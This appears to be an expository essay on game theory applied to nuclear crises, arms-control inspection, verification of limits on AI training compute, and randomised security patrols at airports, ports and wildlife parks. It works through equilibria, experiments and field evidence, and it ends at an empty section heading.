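In the late 1980s, the political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a full game, which Schelling himself had never done. In Powell's model, two states take turns choosing whether to give in, escalate or attack, and each escalation adds to a risk of all-out war that neither controls. Both sides can escalate in equilibrium only if they are unsure of each other's resolve, which is roughly how much risk each would run before giving in. If both knew which state was more resolved, the less resolved one would give in at once. This is a better explanation of why crises happen than the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, because a state's decision to stand firm depends on its own payoffs and its uncertainty about the other's. But a crisis in the model can end only in victory for one side or in disaster, which rules out a bargain like the one that ended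 the Cuban crisis.

Military strength hardly mattered in these early models. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off between power and risk. A state that uses more force is more likely to prevail but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. Powell finds that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

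Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reaches a less comforting result by making the risk depend on how long the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for a false alarm or a misread map. In his model, if the defender would win a conventional war with probability p, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

n × p(1 − p) / (n × p(1 − p) + α)

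where n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and α how quickly conventional fighting settles matters. If n and α are equal, the chance is 20% for an even fight and about 8% when one side has a 90% chance of winning. States may therefore reduce the nuclear risk by striking hard and finishing quickly, which is how Schram explains the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Nuclear risk can also weaken deterrence, because it makes the defender less willing to fight at all, and the defender may then need a larger conventional army to make its threat believable.

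*Threading the Needle* (2025) departs further from Schelling by arguing that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent when the threatener has a limited option that would succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. On this view, much of the coercive pressure that Schelling attributed to the fear of losing control comes instead from the prospect of losing on the ground.

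### Which game, and who chooses the payoffs

Not everyone agrees that nuclear deterrence is a game of Chicken. In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) argues that Schelling and other theorists modelled the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would exploit even a peaceful rival. Schelling wanted to defend mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in reply. Amadae contends that his choice of game undermined this policy and favoured the rival strategy of preparing to fight and win a nuclear war at every level. President Jimmy Carter, who had come to office hoping for disarmament, made that strategy official in 1980.

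Part of this disagreement arises because the games model different decisions. Zagare uses the Prisoner's Dilemma for an arms race, where each state prefers to arm whatever the other does. Chicken can still apply once the weapons exist and the states must decide whether to back down. It is harder to settle whether a state would attack a peaceful rival if it could. Amadae notes that by the late 1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike. A surprise attack was then no longer better than peace, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Still, Carter's policy can't be blamed entirely on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The threat to retaliate also lacks credibility in the attack game above, which is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. A planner worried about that would have had enough reason to look for threats that a president might actually carry out.

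The freedom to pick the game leads to a more general objection. If an analyst infers the payoffs from the players' actions, the model is bound to explain those actions. Yet the same actions may fit more than one set of payoffs and beliefs. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary avoided mediation and attacked Serbia. The political scientist Jack Levy inferred that it preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, but its conduct also makes sense if Vienna did not believe that Russia would intervene.

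One reply is to fix the rankings in advance and use the same game for several crises. Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour built an escalation game that has since been applied to the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, the July Crisis of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis. The three ended in a capitulation, a world war and a compromise, and in the model the difference depends on what the challenger believed about the defender's willingness to fight. This is an improvement, but the analyst still has to infer those beliefs from the historical record, knowing how each crisis ended.

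It is better to check preferences against evidence other than the outcome, and for Cuba there is now quite a lot. Soviet records show Khrushchev telling his colleagues that if the Soviets fired, the Americans would fire too, and proposing to trade the missiles for a pledge not to attack Cuba. That supports Chicken's ranking of war below backing down, at least for the Soviets. The American records fit Schelling's account of how the game was played less well. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in the transcripts of Kennedy's meetings that nobody wanted to keep raising the stakes to show more resolve than the Soviets.

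## Inspecting an arms-control treaty

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

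Melvin Dresher, who had helped run the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment at RAND, studied this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He asked how an inspector who is allowed to examine only a fixed number of events should choose them when the other side may be hiding a violation among them. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), research on such games first concentrated on the test ban, from about 1961 to 1968. It then moved to nuclear material accounting under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after 1985 to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present the same problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler.

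### One chance to inspect and one chance to cheat

The simplest inspection game has one period. A state decides whether to comply with a treaty or cheat, and an inspector decides, without seeing that choice, whether to inspect. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by k and always catches cheating in time to prevent the harm. If the state cheats undetected, it gains g and the inspector loses L. If it is caught, it loses b. All four numbers are positive, and k is smaller than L, since otherwise the inspector would have no reason to inspect. The inspector's payoff is listed first.

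| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −k, 0 | −k, −b |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −L, g |

The players chase each other round the table, as the guard and the attacker did in the two-site game, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Let the inspector inspect with probability p. Complying earns the state 0, and cheating earns it (1 − p)g − pb. The state is indifferent when

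p = g/(g + b)

Let the state cheat with probability q. Inspecting costs the inspector k for certain, and not inspecting costs qL on average. The inspector is indifferent when

q = k/L

With g = 1, b = 4, k = 1 and L = 10, the inspector inspects 20% of the time and the state cheats 10% of the time. Suppose the treaty's members agree on harsher sanctions that raise b from 4 to 9.

| | b = 4 | b = 9 |
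|---|---|---|
| Probability of inspection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of cheating | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of undetected cheating | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Inspector's expected payoff | −1 | −1 |
| State's expected payoff | 0 | 0 |

Inspections fall by half, but the amount of cheating does not change. Slightly more of it goes undetected because there are fewer inspections. The inspector's savings on inspections exactly offset the harm from the additional undetected violations.

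Cheaper inspections reduce cheating. If k falls from 1 to 0.5, the state cheats 5% of the time instead of 10%, and the inspector's expected loss halves. The inspection rate stays at 20% because it depends only on the state's payoffs.

### Does a heavier penalty deter anyone?

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this oddity to criticise a good deal of policy analysis. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with deciding whether to speed. The police respond to how drivers behave, while the chance of rain is the same whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. An analyst who treats the chance of meeting a patrol like the chance of rain commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and wrongly concludes that larger fines reduce speeding. He finds the same mistake in work on regulation, economic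 sanctions and organisations.

Some evidence fits Tsebelis's argument. Rauhut and Junker (2009) note in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* that field studies disagree about whether more severe punishment reduces crime, and that one large review advised accepting that it doesn't. But a null result is weak support for Tsebelis in particular, because punishments would also fail to deter if offenders didn't know about them or didn't expect to be caught.

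Tsebelis's critics mostly objected to the set-up of his game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco objects that police and offenders meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objects that two players are too few and that Tsebelis made technical errors. Tsebelis defends his original analysis in the same exchange. Repetition matters for treaties too, because an inspector who expects to return next year has a reason to build a reputation for inspecting.

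Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) give the more damaging reply in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* They show that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Even with simultaneous moves, it requires a discrete set of policies and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. In the treaty game, for example, a change large enough to make g negative ends cheating, because the state then prefers to comply even if nobody inspects. A treaty might achieve this without inspectors by giving its members a benefit they would lose by building the forbidden weapon.

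It also matters who receives the penalty. If the inspector collects a fine F from a state it catches, inspecting costs k − qF on average, and the state's equilibrium probability of cheating falls from k/L to k/(L + F). With F = 10, the state cheats 5% of the time instead of 10%. Rewarding compliance can increase cheating. If the inspector must pay a bonus of 1 whenever it finds an inspected state compliant, inspections become less attractive, and the probability of cheating rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

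### Inspection games in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the penalty result on 196 subjects, using a design that Rauhut and Junker describe in detail. Students at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, so that they had their own money to lose. The computer then made half of them inspectors and half potential thieves, and for 30 rounds it shuffled them into groups of two inspectors and two thieves. A thief could steal from the other thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one thief and could pay 5 points to inspect, receiving 10 for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between sessions.

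In equilibrium, theft should occur half the time at either level of punishment, because a theft rate of 5/10 keeps the inspectors indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Inspections should fall from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%) at the higher punishment. In *Crime and Punishment*, a presentation of the experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the higher punishment cut theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15, compared with predicted cuts of zero and 63.

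The thieves played better than the inspectors, responding sensibly to the inspections they actually faced. When punishment was low, inspectors checked too rarely, so stealing was worthwhile, and people stole more than half the time. When punishment was high, inspectors checked too often, and people stole less. Rauhut and Junker compared the data with simulated players whose learning or decisions were somewhat random, and concluded that people are limited in both learning and decision-making. On their account, punishment deters because people are not the perfect strategists that the equilibrium assumes. Rauhut also found that subjects learned slowly from their opponents' past behavior, so thirty rounds may not have been enough for them to adjust.

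Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, later varied the inspectors' incentives instead, with 200 subjects playing as citizens who could steal and inspectors who could catch them. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the equilibrium predicts, but also increased inspections, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as the other side's.

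*Encouraging Compliance* (Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who broke a standard with bonuses for people who met it. Theory predicted that fines would improve compliance and bonuses would reduce it, for the reasons worked out above. The fines did improve compliance, but the bonuses had a much weaker effect on it than predicted. This is encouraging for proposals to reward states that keep their promises.

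The subjects were students playing for a few euros, and a foreign ministry with a year to think might play closer to equilibrium. It might also have less experience to learn from, since few governments decide thirty times whether to cheat on a treaty. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that sanctions for cheating are pointless. Sanctions deter cheating as long as inspectors don't cut inspections as far as equilibrium play requires.

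### Announcing the odds

An inspector can do better by promising not to relax its inspections. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, lets the inspector announce a mixed strategy before the other side chooses. The other side cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and can hardly announce a probability of cheating.

If the inspector in the game with b = 4 commits to inspecting with probability 0.21, cheating earns the state an expected 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, so the state complies. The inspector's expected loss falls from 1 in the simultaneous game to 0.21, all of it from carrying out inspections. The state gets 0 in both games. The inspection rate has barely changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the state knowing the rate in advance.

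At an announced inspection rate of exactly 0.2, the state is indifferent between complying and cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why it complies in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the state cheated at 0.2, the inspector would have no best announcement, because for any rate above 0.2 there would be a better one slightly closer to 0.2. In practice, the inspector should announce a rate slightly above 0.2.

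The penalty paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate before the state moves. Raising b to 9 then lowers the rate needed for deterrence to 0.1, which halves the cost of inspection. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen make this point about moving first, and it is why the order of moves matters more to treaty design than the size of the sanctions.

How far above 0.2 the inspector should set its rate depends on how well it knows the state's payoffs. Suppose that it announces 0.21, but the state's gain from cheating is really 2. The rate needed to deter cheating is then 2/6, or 1/3, so the state cheats every time and the inspector's expected loss is 0.21 + 0.79 × 10 = 8.11. Announcing 0.34 would have deterred cheating and kept the expected loss to 0.34. An inspector with doubts should therefore set the rate well above its estimate of what is needed, because some unnecessary inspections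 do much less harm than a rate too low to deter cheating.

The promise to inspect must also be believable. Once the state has decided to comply, each inspection is a waste, so the inspector would like to cancel it. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" or similar device that calls for inspections with a probability everyone can verify. A treaty could also oblige the inspectorate to spend a fixed budget on visits, which removes the temptation to save the money. This is commitment in the same sense as in nuclear deterrence, but it is much easier to carry out because it requires paying for a visit rather than starting a war.

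### Spreading inspections over time

Dresher's inspector instead had a fixed number of visits and had to decide when to use them, while the other side counted how many were left. Dresher solved such games recursively, starting with the shortest and using its value to solve the next longer one.

An inspector can make one inspection in two periods, and a state wants to violate the treaty once. The game is zero-sum. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 if a violation succeeds, and 0 if none happens. The table gives the inspector's payoffs for each pair of choices in the first period.

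| First period | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1 | 1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

The two entries in the left column depend on what the state will do in the second period. If the inspector has used its visit on a compliant state, the state then violates safely. If the inspector has waited, it can still inspect, so the state complies.

If the inspector inspects first with probability p, its expected payoff is −p against a state that complies and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against one that violates. These are equal at p = 1/3. The same calculation for the state gives a 1/3 chance of violating at once, and the value of the game is −1/3.

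With three periods, only one entry in the table changes. An inspector who waits while the state complies now faces the two-period game, so that payoff is −1/3 instead of 0. The value of the new game is −1/2, and the single visit falls in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the last with probability 1/2. Von Stengel shows that, in general, a single inspection is equally likely in every period except the last, which is more likely than the others when being caught carries a penalty.

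For n periods, m inspections and one violation, he gives the value in closed form. If an undetected violation is worth 1 to the state and being caught costs it b, the state's expected gain is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Treating each suspicious tremor as a period, one can put the numbers from the test-ban talks into this formula.

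| State's expected gain | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tremors, b = 1 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 100 tremors, b = 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 tremors, b = 10 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

With ten ambiguous tremors a year, the American quota would make cheating much harder than the Soviet one would. With a hundred, neither quota achieves much unless the penalty for being caught is severe. Better seismometers could have done more than four extra visits by reducing the number of ambiguous tremors. The model pessimistically assumes that all tremors look alike to the inspector, but it suggests that this number mattered more than the number of inspections, which the two governments were arguing over.

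The recursion implicitly assumes that the inspector knows after each period whether a violation took place, even when nobody inspected. This assumption is awkward, but it does no harm if the state plans only one violation. Once that violation has succeeded, nothing the inspector does matters, so the inspector can act as though it were still to come. Von Stengel extends the argument to states that plan several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material of which the last completes a bomb. The inspection probabilities do not depend on how many violations the state intends, provided the penalty for each is proportional to what the state would have gained from it.

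Commitment also helps the inspector here. In a treaty, a caught violation is usually bad for both sides, because it means the regime has failed. Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector's payoff from catching a violation is -1/2 instead of 1. The inspector then loses 2/3 on average in the simultaneous game. If it commits to the same inspection probability of 1/3, the state violates only after the inspection has been used, and the inspector's average loss falls to 1/3.

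### Why an indifferent player would randomise

Both sides in the simultaneous treaty game are indifferent between their options, like the attacker in the two-site game, so it is not obvious what the 20% and the 10% mean. Game theorists have interpreted these percentages in several ways.

The most literal interpretation of a mixed strategy is concealment. A player randomises because any pattern might leak or be guessed. This fits inspectors quite well, and it fits perfectly when they can commit to their odds. An inspector that announces its odds strictly prefers to randomise, rather than being indifferent. In the example with b = 4, its loss is 10 if it never inspects, 1 if it always inspects, and 0.2 if it inspects a fifth of the time. The interpretation is much less convincing for the state, because it is hard to imagine a cabinet deciding by lot whether to build a secret weapon.

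Harsanyi's answer, known as purification, replaces the lottery with small private variations in payoffs. In the treaty game, suppose that the inspector's cost k varies uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1 from one occasion to the next, perhaps with the price of flights, and that the state's gain g varies over the same range. Each side knows only its own figure. The inspector then inspects when its cost is below about 0.943, which happens 21.3% of the time. The state cheats when its gain is above about 1.081, which happens 9.4% of the time. If the range shrinks to 0.99–1.01, the frequencies become 20.1% and 9.9%, almost the 20% and 10% of the original game.

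One can also read the probabilities as beliefs, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem. "The state cheats with probability 0.1" then describes the inspector's uncertainty about a state that has already decided whether to cheat.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein was not satisfied with any of these interpretations. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), he wrote that people like to have a reason for what they do and, outside Las Vegas, rarely use a roulette wheel to decide. *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), which he wrote with Osborne, adds that if a manager's choice depends on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium. An analyst who relies on such hidden factors should be able to identify them. Rubinstein also objected that the belief interpretation gives up most of the theory's predictive power, because an equilibrium that describes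 only the inspector's beliefs is consistent with the state either cheating or complying.

Rubinstein's doubts seem justified for the state's side of the treaty game, and they make the 10% figure a poor forecast of how often states cheat. They barely weaken the case for the inspector's 20%, which is good advice about how often to inspect even for someone who thinks the state's behaviour is not random at all.

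### Limits on AI training

Proposals to limit the training of powerful AI systems face Dresher's problem again. A typical limit would cap the computation used to train any one model, and enforcing it would require a way to catch states that secretly exceed it. Whether states would want such an agreement is a separate question, which depends on the payoffs of the race to build AGI.

Most of the work so far concerns what inspectors could examine. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check snapshots from a sample of chips against the developer's records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to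 them and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that much of the technology still has to be built or stress-tested.

There seems to be no published paper that models limits on AI training as an inspection game. Shavit's sampling calculation comes close, but it asks how many chips to examine for a given chance of detection, and not what chance of detection would make a state comply. The treaty game gives a rough answer. If an inspection catches a violation only with probability d, the rate needed for deterrence rises from g/(g + b) to

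g / (d(g + b))

With g = 1 and b = 4, inspections that detect a violation half the time must take place 40% of the time to deter cheating, compared with 20% if they always detect it. If they detect it less than 20% of the time, no inspection rate is high enough. This is a good argument for several layers of checks. Six independent layers that each catch a violation 30% of the time would together catch it 88% of the time, though a state that had evaded one layer might well have evaded others.

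The penalty is harder to arrange because a state caught after a training run has finished may keep the model, copy it and use it, whereas a state caught cheating in the treaty game loses what it hoped to gain. If the state keeps the gain g and faces a sanction F, deterrence requires an inspection rate above g/F, even if inspections never miss a violation. When F is smaller than g, even certain detection isn't enough to deter it. Inspectors therefore need to arrive before the run ends.

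Longer training runs are easier for inspectors to deter. Suppose there are five periods and one inspection, and the cheating state's payoff is 1 for completing a run and −1 for being caught in the run's last period. In von Stengel's model, a run that fits into one period gives the state an expected gain of 2/3. A run that takes three periods and is worthless until it ends gives only 1/3, because the inspector has three chances to interrupt it. Better algorithms and faster chips shorten the run needed to reach a given capability, so an inspection schedule that deters cheating one year may be too slow the next.

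## Randomised security patrols at airports and ports

The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) face the same problem as the treaty inspector, but with many places to inspect. Several roads lead into the airport, passengers use eight terminals, and there are too few officers and bomb-sniffing dogs to cover everything at once. Until 2007, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated it among the roads in a fixed order. Anyone who recorded the order could predict which roads would have no checkpoint on a given day.

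In August 2007 the police began scheduling checkpoints with a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), and in November they began using it for dog patrols. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the game behind it. The police commit to a mixed strategy, and an attacker watches them long enough to learn the probabilities, then picks a target. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals respond. Moving first helps the police for the same reason it helps an inspector who announces the odds of an inspection.

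### Three terminals and one guard

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) sets out the general model. The defender has fewer guards than targets. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if it is attacked while guarded and one if it is attacked while unguarded. Guarding the attacked target always raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. The game need not be zero-sum, and at LAX it wasn't, because an attacker may gain from the publicity even if the police catch them.

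One of their examples has a single guard and three targets, which could be three terminals.

| | Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | Terminal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, unguarded | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker's payoff, guarded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff, unguarded | −11 | −3 | −3 |
| Defender's payoff, guarded | −10 | 0 | 0 |

An attack on terminal 1 is a disaster whether or not the guard is there, so the defender mainly wants the attacker to go somewhere else.

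Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the probabilities that the guard is at each terminal. The attacker expects 3 − 2c₁ from terminal 1, 2 − 2c₂ from terminal 2 and 2 − 2c₃ from terminal 3, and strikes wherever the figure is highest. To find the best schedule, take each terminal in turn, find the schedule that serves the defender best among those that send the attacker there, and then compare the three results. Any schedule that sends the attacker to terminal 1 costs the defender more than 10. To send the attacker to terminal 2 or 3, the guard must make terminal 1 no more attractive than the others, and should spend all the remaining time at terminals 2 and 3. That gives

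3 − 2c₁ = 2 − 2c₂ = 2 − 2c₃, with c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1

The solution is c₁ = 2/3 and c₂ = c₃ = 1/6, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 5/3 at every terminal. An indifferent attacker might still choose terminal 1, so the defender should raise c₁ slightly above 2/3.

| Time at terminals 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's best target | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Terminal 1 | −10.67 |
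| 1, 0, 0 | Terminal 2 or 3 | −3 |
| 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 | Terminal 2 or 3 | −2.52 |

Randomising evenly is much worse here than not randomising at all. The optimal schedule can leave some targets unprotected. For example, a fourth terminal worth 1.5 to the attacker when unguarded would get none of the guard's time, because the attacker can already expect 5/3 elsewhere.

### Several kinds of attacker

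The airport police didn't know whether they faced terrorists, smugglers or ordinary criminals, whose goals differ. ARMOR therefore used a separate payoff table for each type of attacker and a probability of facing that type. One schedule has to work against every type, and each type makes its own best response to it.

Suppose that the attacker in the three-terminal game may instead be a smuggler, who gains 2 by using terminal 2 when it is unguarded and nothing otherwise, while the defender's payoffs stay the same. If the probability of a smuggler is below 1/3, the best schedule doesn't change. Between 1/3 and about 0.84, the guard should split the time evenly between terminals 1 and 2. Above that, the guard should always stay at terminal 2. Because the schedule changes in jumps, a rough estimate of the mix of attackers is often good enough. At LAX, Pita and colleagues tested two attacker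 types and found that the schedule hardly changed as long as the police had at least a 10% chance of facing each type.

These games are hard to compute. In the largest LAX game, the police had 784 ways to deploy the dogs, and each type of attacker had eight options, which were to attack one of seven terminals or not to attack. With four types, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of choices. An older method, which solved a separate problem for each combination, failed to finish within twenty minutes with three types. ARMOR's algorithm treats the types separately and handled four in under 80 seconds.

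After calculating the probabilities, the program draws a schedule from them. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance after a tip about a particular road, and the program displays a warning if their changes distort the probabilities too much. The designers first gave the dog handlers very detailed schedules, but the handlers preferred looser ones that let them respond to events in the terminal.

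### Attackers who may not be watching

The assumption that the attacker knows the probabilities is a strong one. Surveillance takes time and risks arrest, and undercover officers are hard to count. An attacker who does no surveillance is playing the simultaneous game, so the defender seems to need to know which game it is playing before choosing a schedule.

At an airport, the defender can use the same randomised schedule whether or not the attacker learns its probabilities before striking. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, and the attacker strikes only one target, then the best schedule to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. In both cases the defender should keep the attacker's best expected payoff as low as possible. If a committed defender left it higher than necessary, they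 could add protection to all the targets that offer the attacker that payoff, and so do better whichever one was attacked. In the simultaneous game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs, where equilibrium requires minimising the attacker's best payoff. Also as in a zero-sum game, each of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with each of the attacker's, so the defender can safely choose any of them.

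In the three-terminal game, the guard's probabilities are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 whether or not the attacker is watching, apart from the slight tilt. But the defender's expected payoff is about −2.5 if the attacker watches and −7.2 in the simultaneous game, where the attacker strikes terminal 1 with probability 3/5. The defender is better off being watched, which is a good reason to publicise the patrols.

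LAX meets the condition because a dog covers one terminal at a time. Federal air marshals, whose flights have been scheduled by a sister program called IRIS since 2009, don't meet it because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Suppose one tour covers two flights that interest attackers, and an attack on the second would be far worse than an attack on the first. A marshal who always flies that tour may push attackers towards the second flight. It may be better to spend half the time on a tour nobody wants to attack, so that the first flight remains tempting, but this works only if attackers have noticed the marshal's absences. Such cases seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings and found that, with a single attacker, the schedule designed for attackers who observe patrols conflicted with the one for attackers who don't in fewer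 than 6% of games.

Conflicts are much more common when the attacker can strike two targets at once. In the three-terminal game, the best schedule to commit to is still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which leads the attacker to strike terminals 2 and 3. But in the only Nash equilibrium, terminal 1 gets no guard and the attacker always strikes it. The defender can't influence an attacker who doesn't observe the schedule, so the guard goes to the other terminals, where it reduces the damage by 3 instead of 1.

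| Defender's expected payoff | Attacker sees the schedule | Attacker plays the Nash equilibrium unseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment schedule | about −5 | −12.8 |
| Nash schedule | −12.5 | −12.5 |

With these payoffs, the commitment schedule is better if the chance that the attacker is watching is more than about 4%. Other payoffs would give a different threshold, but a defender who is unsure about surveillance can at least make this comparison.

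### Attackers who make mistakes

A schedule that leaves the attacker almost indifferent between targets relies on the attacker noticing small differences. Quantal-response models drop that requirement. The attacker strikes target i with probability

e^(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i and λ measures how sharply the attacker responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. A later version replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the guard's probability, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. Researchers fit the weights to people's actual choices, since people may pay too much or too little attention to any of the three.

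If the guard covers the three terminals with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, a quantal-response attacker strikes each terminal a third of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is −5.1. If λ = 1, keeping the guard permanently at terminal 1 would give −4.1, so the supposedly optimal schedule does worse against this attacker than a predictable one. The LAX games seem to have been less sensitive to assumptions about the attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) recalculated the results for the dog patrols with attackers who broke ties at random or in the way worst for the police, and the payoffs barely changed.

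People also played the attacker in laboratory tests of ARMOR's schedules. Subjects saw the payoffs for robbing pirates of their gold and earned money according to how well they did. What they were told about how the pirates guarded the gold ranged from nothing to everything. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a large margin, and schedules designed to exploit human mistakes did better still against some subjects. This is good evidence that the weights used in randomising patrols matter when attackers are fallible, although uniform randomisation is a weak baseline and paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

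The US Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, which began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston in 2011, used a quantal-response attacker from the start.

### Evidence from the airport and the port

The most quoted result for ARMOR is a calculation in which three dogs on its schedule did better than six dogs assigned to terminals evenly at random. On one Friday, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with the three dogs and −1.47 with the six. The calculation assumes that the designers had the attacker's payoffs right and that the attacker always responds optimally. ARMOR's schedule is optimal in that model, so it couldn't do worse than another schedule with the same number of dogs. The size of the gap is informative only if the payoffs, which came from interviews with security experts, are roughly right.

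The comparison with the old checkpoint rota needs fewer assumptions, because a repeating sequence is easier to avoid than a random one. But the change in scheduling also came with a larger budget, which paid for several checkpoints at a time instead of one.

Police records don't separate the two effects. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including 22 guns in one stop, and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and the airport treats as sensitive the arrest figures needed for a before-and-after comparison.

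Red-team exercises, in which security staff play the attacker, are more realistic, but airports rarely run them because they are expensive and hard to repeat, and someone could be shot during a live one. The Coast Guard had a team assess the port of Boston from an attacker's point of view before and after it introduced PROTECT. Eric Shieh and colleagues reported in 2012 that the team found deterrence had improved. The finding rests on expert judgement of how discouraging the patrols looked, not on a count of abandoned attacks.

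Nobody can count the attacks that randomised patrols have deterred, because that would require knowing how many would have happened without them. The absence of attacks doesn't settle the question either. If an airport could expect one serious attack every twenty years without patrols, it would have a 61% chance of going ten years without an attack even if the patrols were useless, and a 78% chance if they halved the risk. Such a decade is almost no evidence either way. Turning the program off on alternate months would be a better test, but no airport could responsibly do that. Even a real fall in attacks at LAX might mean only that attackers had gone elsewhere.

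### Rangers and poachers

Poaching happens often enough to provide far more data. Rangers in African and Asian parks look for wire snares over areas much too large to search. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) began in 2014 as a patrol planner that modelled poachers with quantal response. According to *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), machine learning later replaced this behavioural model because collections of decision trees predicted poaching more accurately. The paper also describes a one-month field test of one such system, followed by a five-month controlled trial of a hybrid.

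Trials like these mainly test how well a program predicts where poachers go. If rangers find more snares in the squares it marks as risky, its predictions are good, but this doesn't show whether the patrols reduce poaching. Other studies find that heavier patrolling lowers poaching in a square but shifts some of it to neighbouring squares, so counting snares only in the patrolled squares would overstate the benefit. Rangers also miss many snares, which makes a square where they find none look safer than it is.

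Kong and colleagues try to correct for missed snares by estimating separately where poaching occurs and how likely a patrol is to detect it. They tested the method on past records from two Ugandan parks. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.411 at Murchison Falls and 0.205 at Queen Elizabeth National Park, compared with 0.367 and 0.186 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The gains are modest, and the tests don't show that a ranger following the forecasts would protect more animals. The group plans pilots in Uganda and Nigeria.

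Moving from game theory to forecasting has a drawback, because forecasting means treating the poacher a little like Tsebelis's rain, which doesn't respond to what people do. Rangers who always go to the riskiest square on the map also become predictable themselves. Kong and colleagues partly deal with this by including the previous month's patrols among the inputs, but somebody still has to decide how to randomise next month's patrols.

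### Patrol systems in 2025 and 2026

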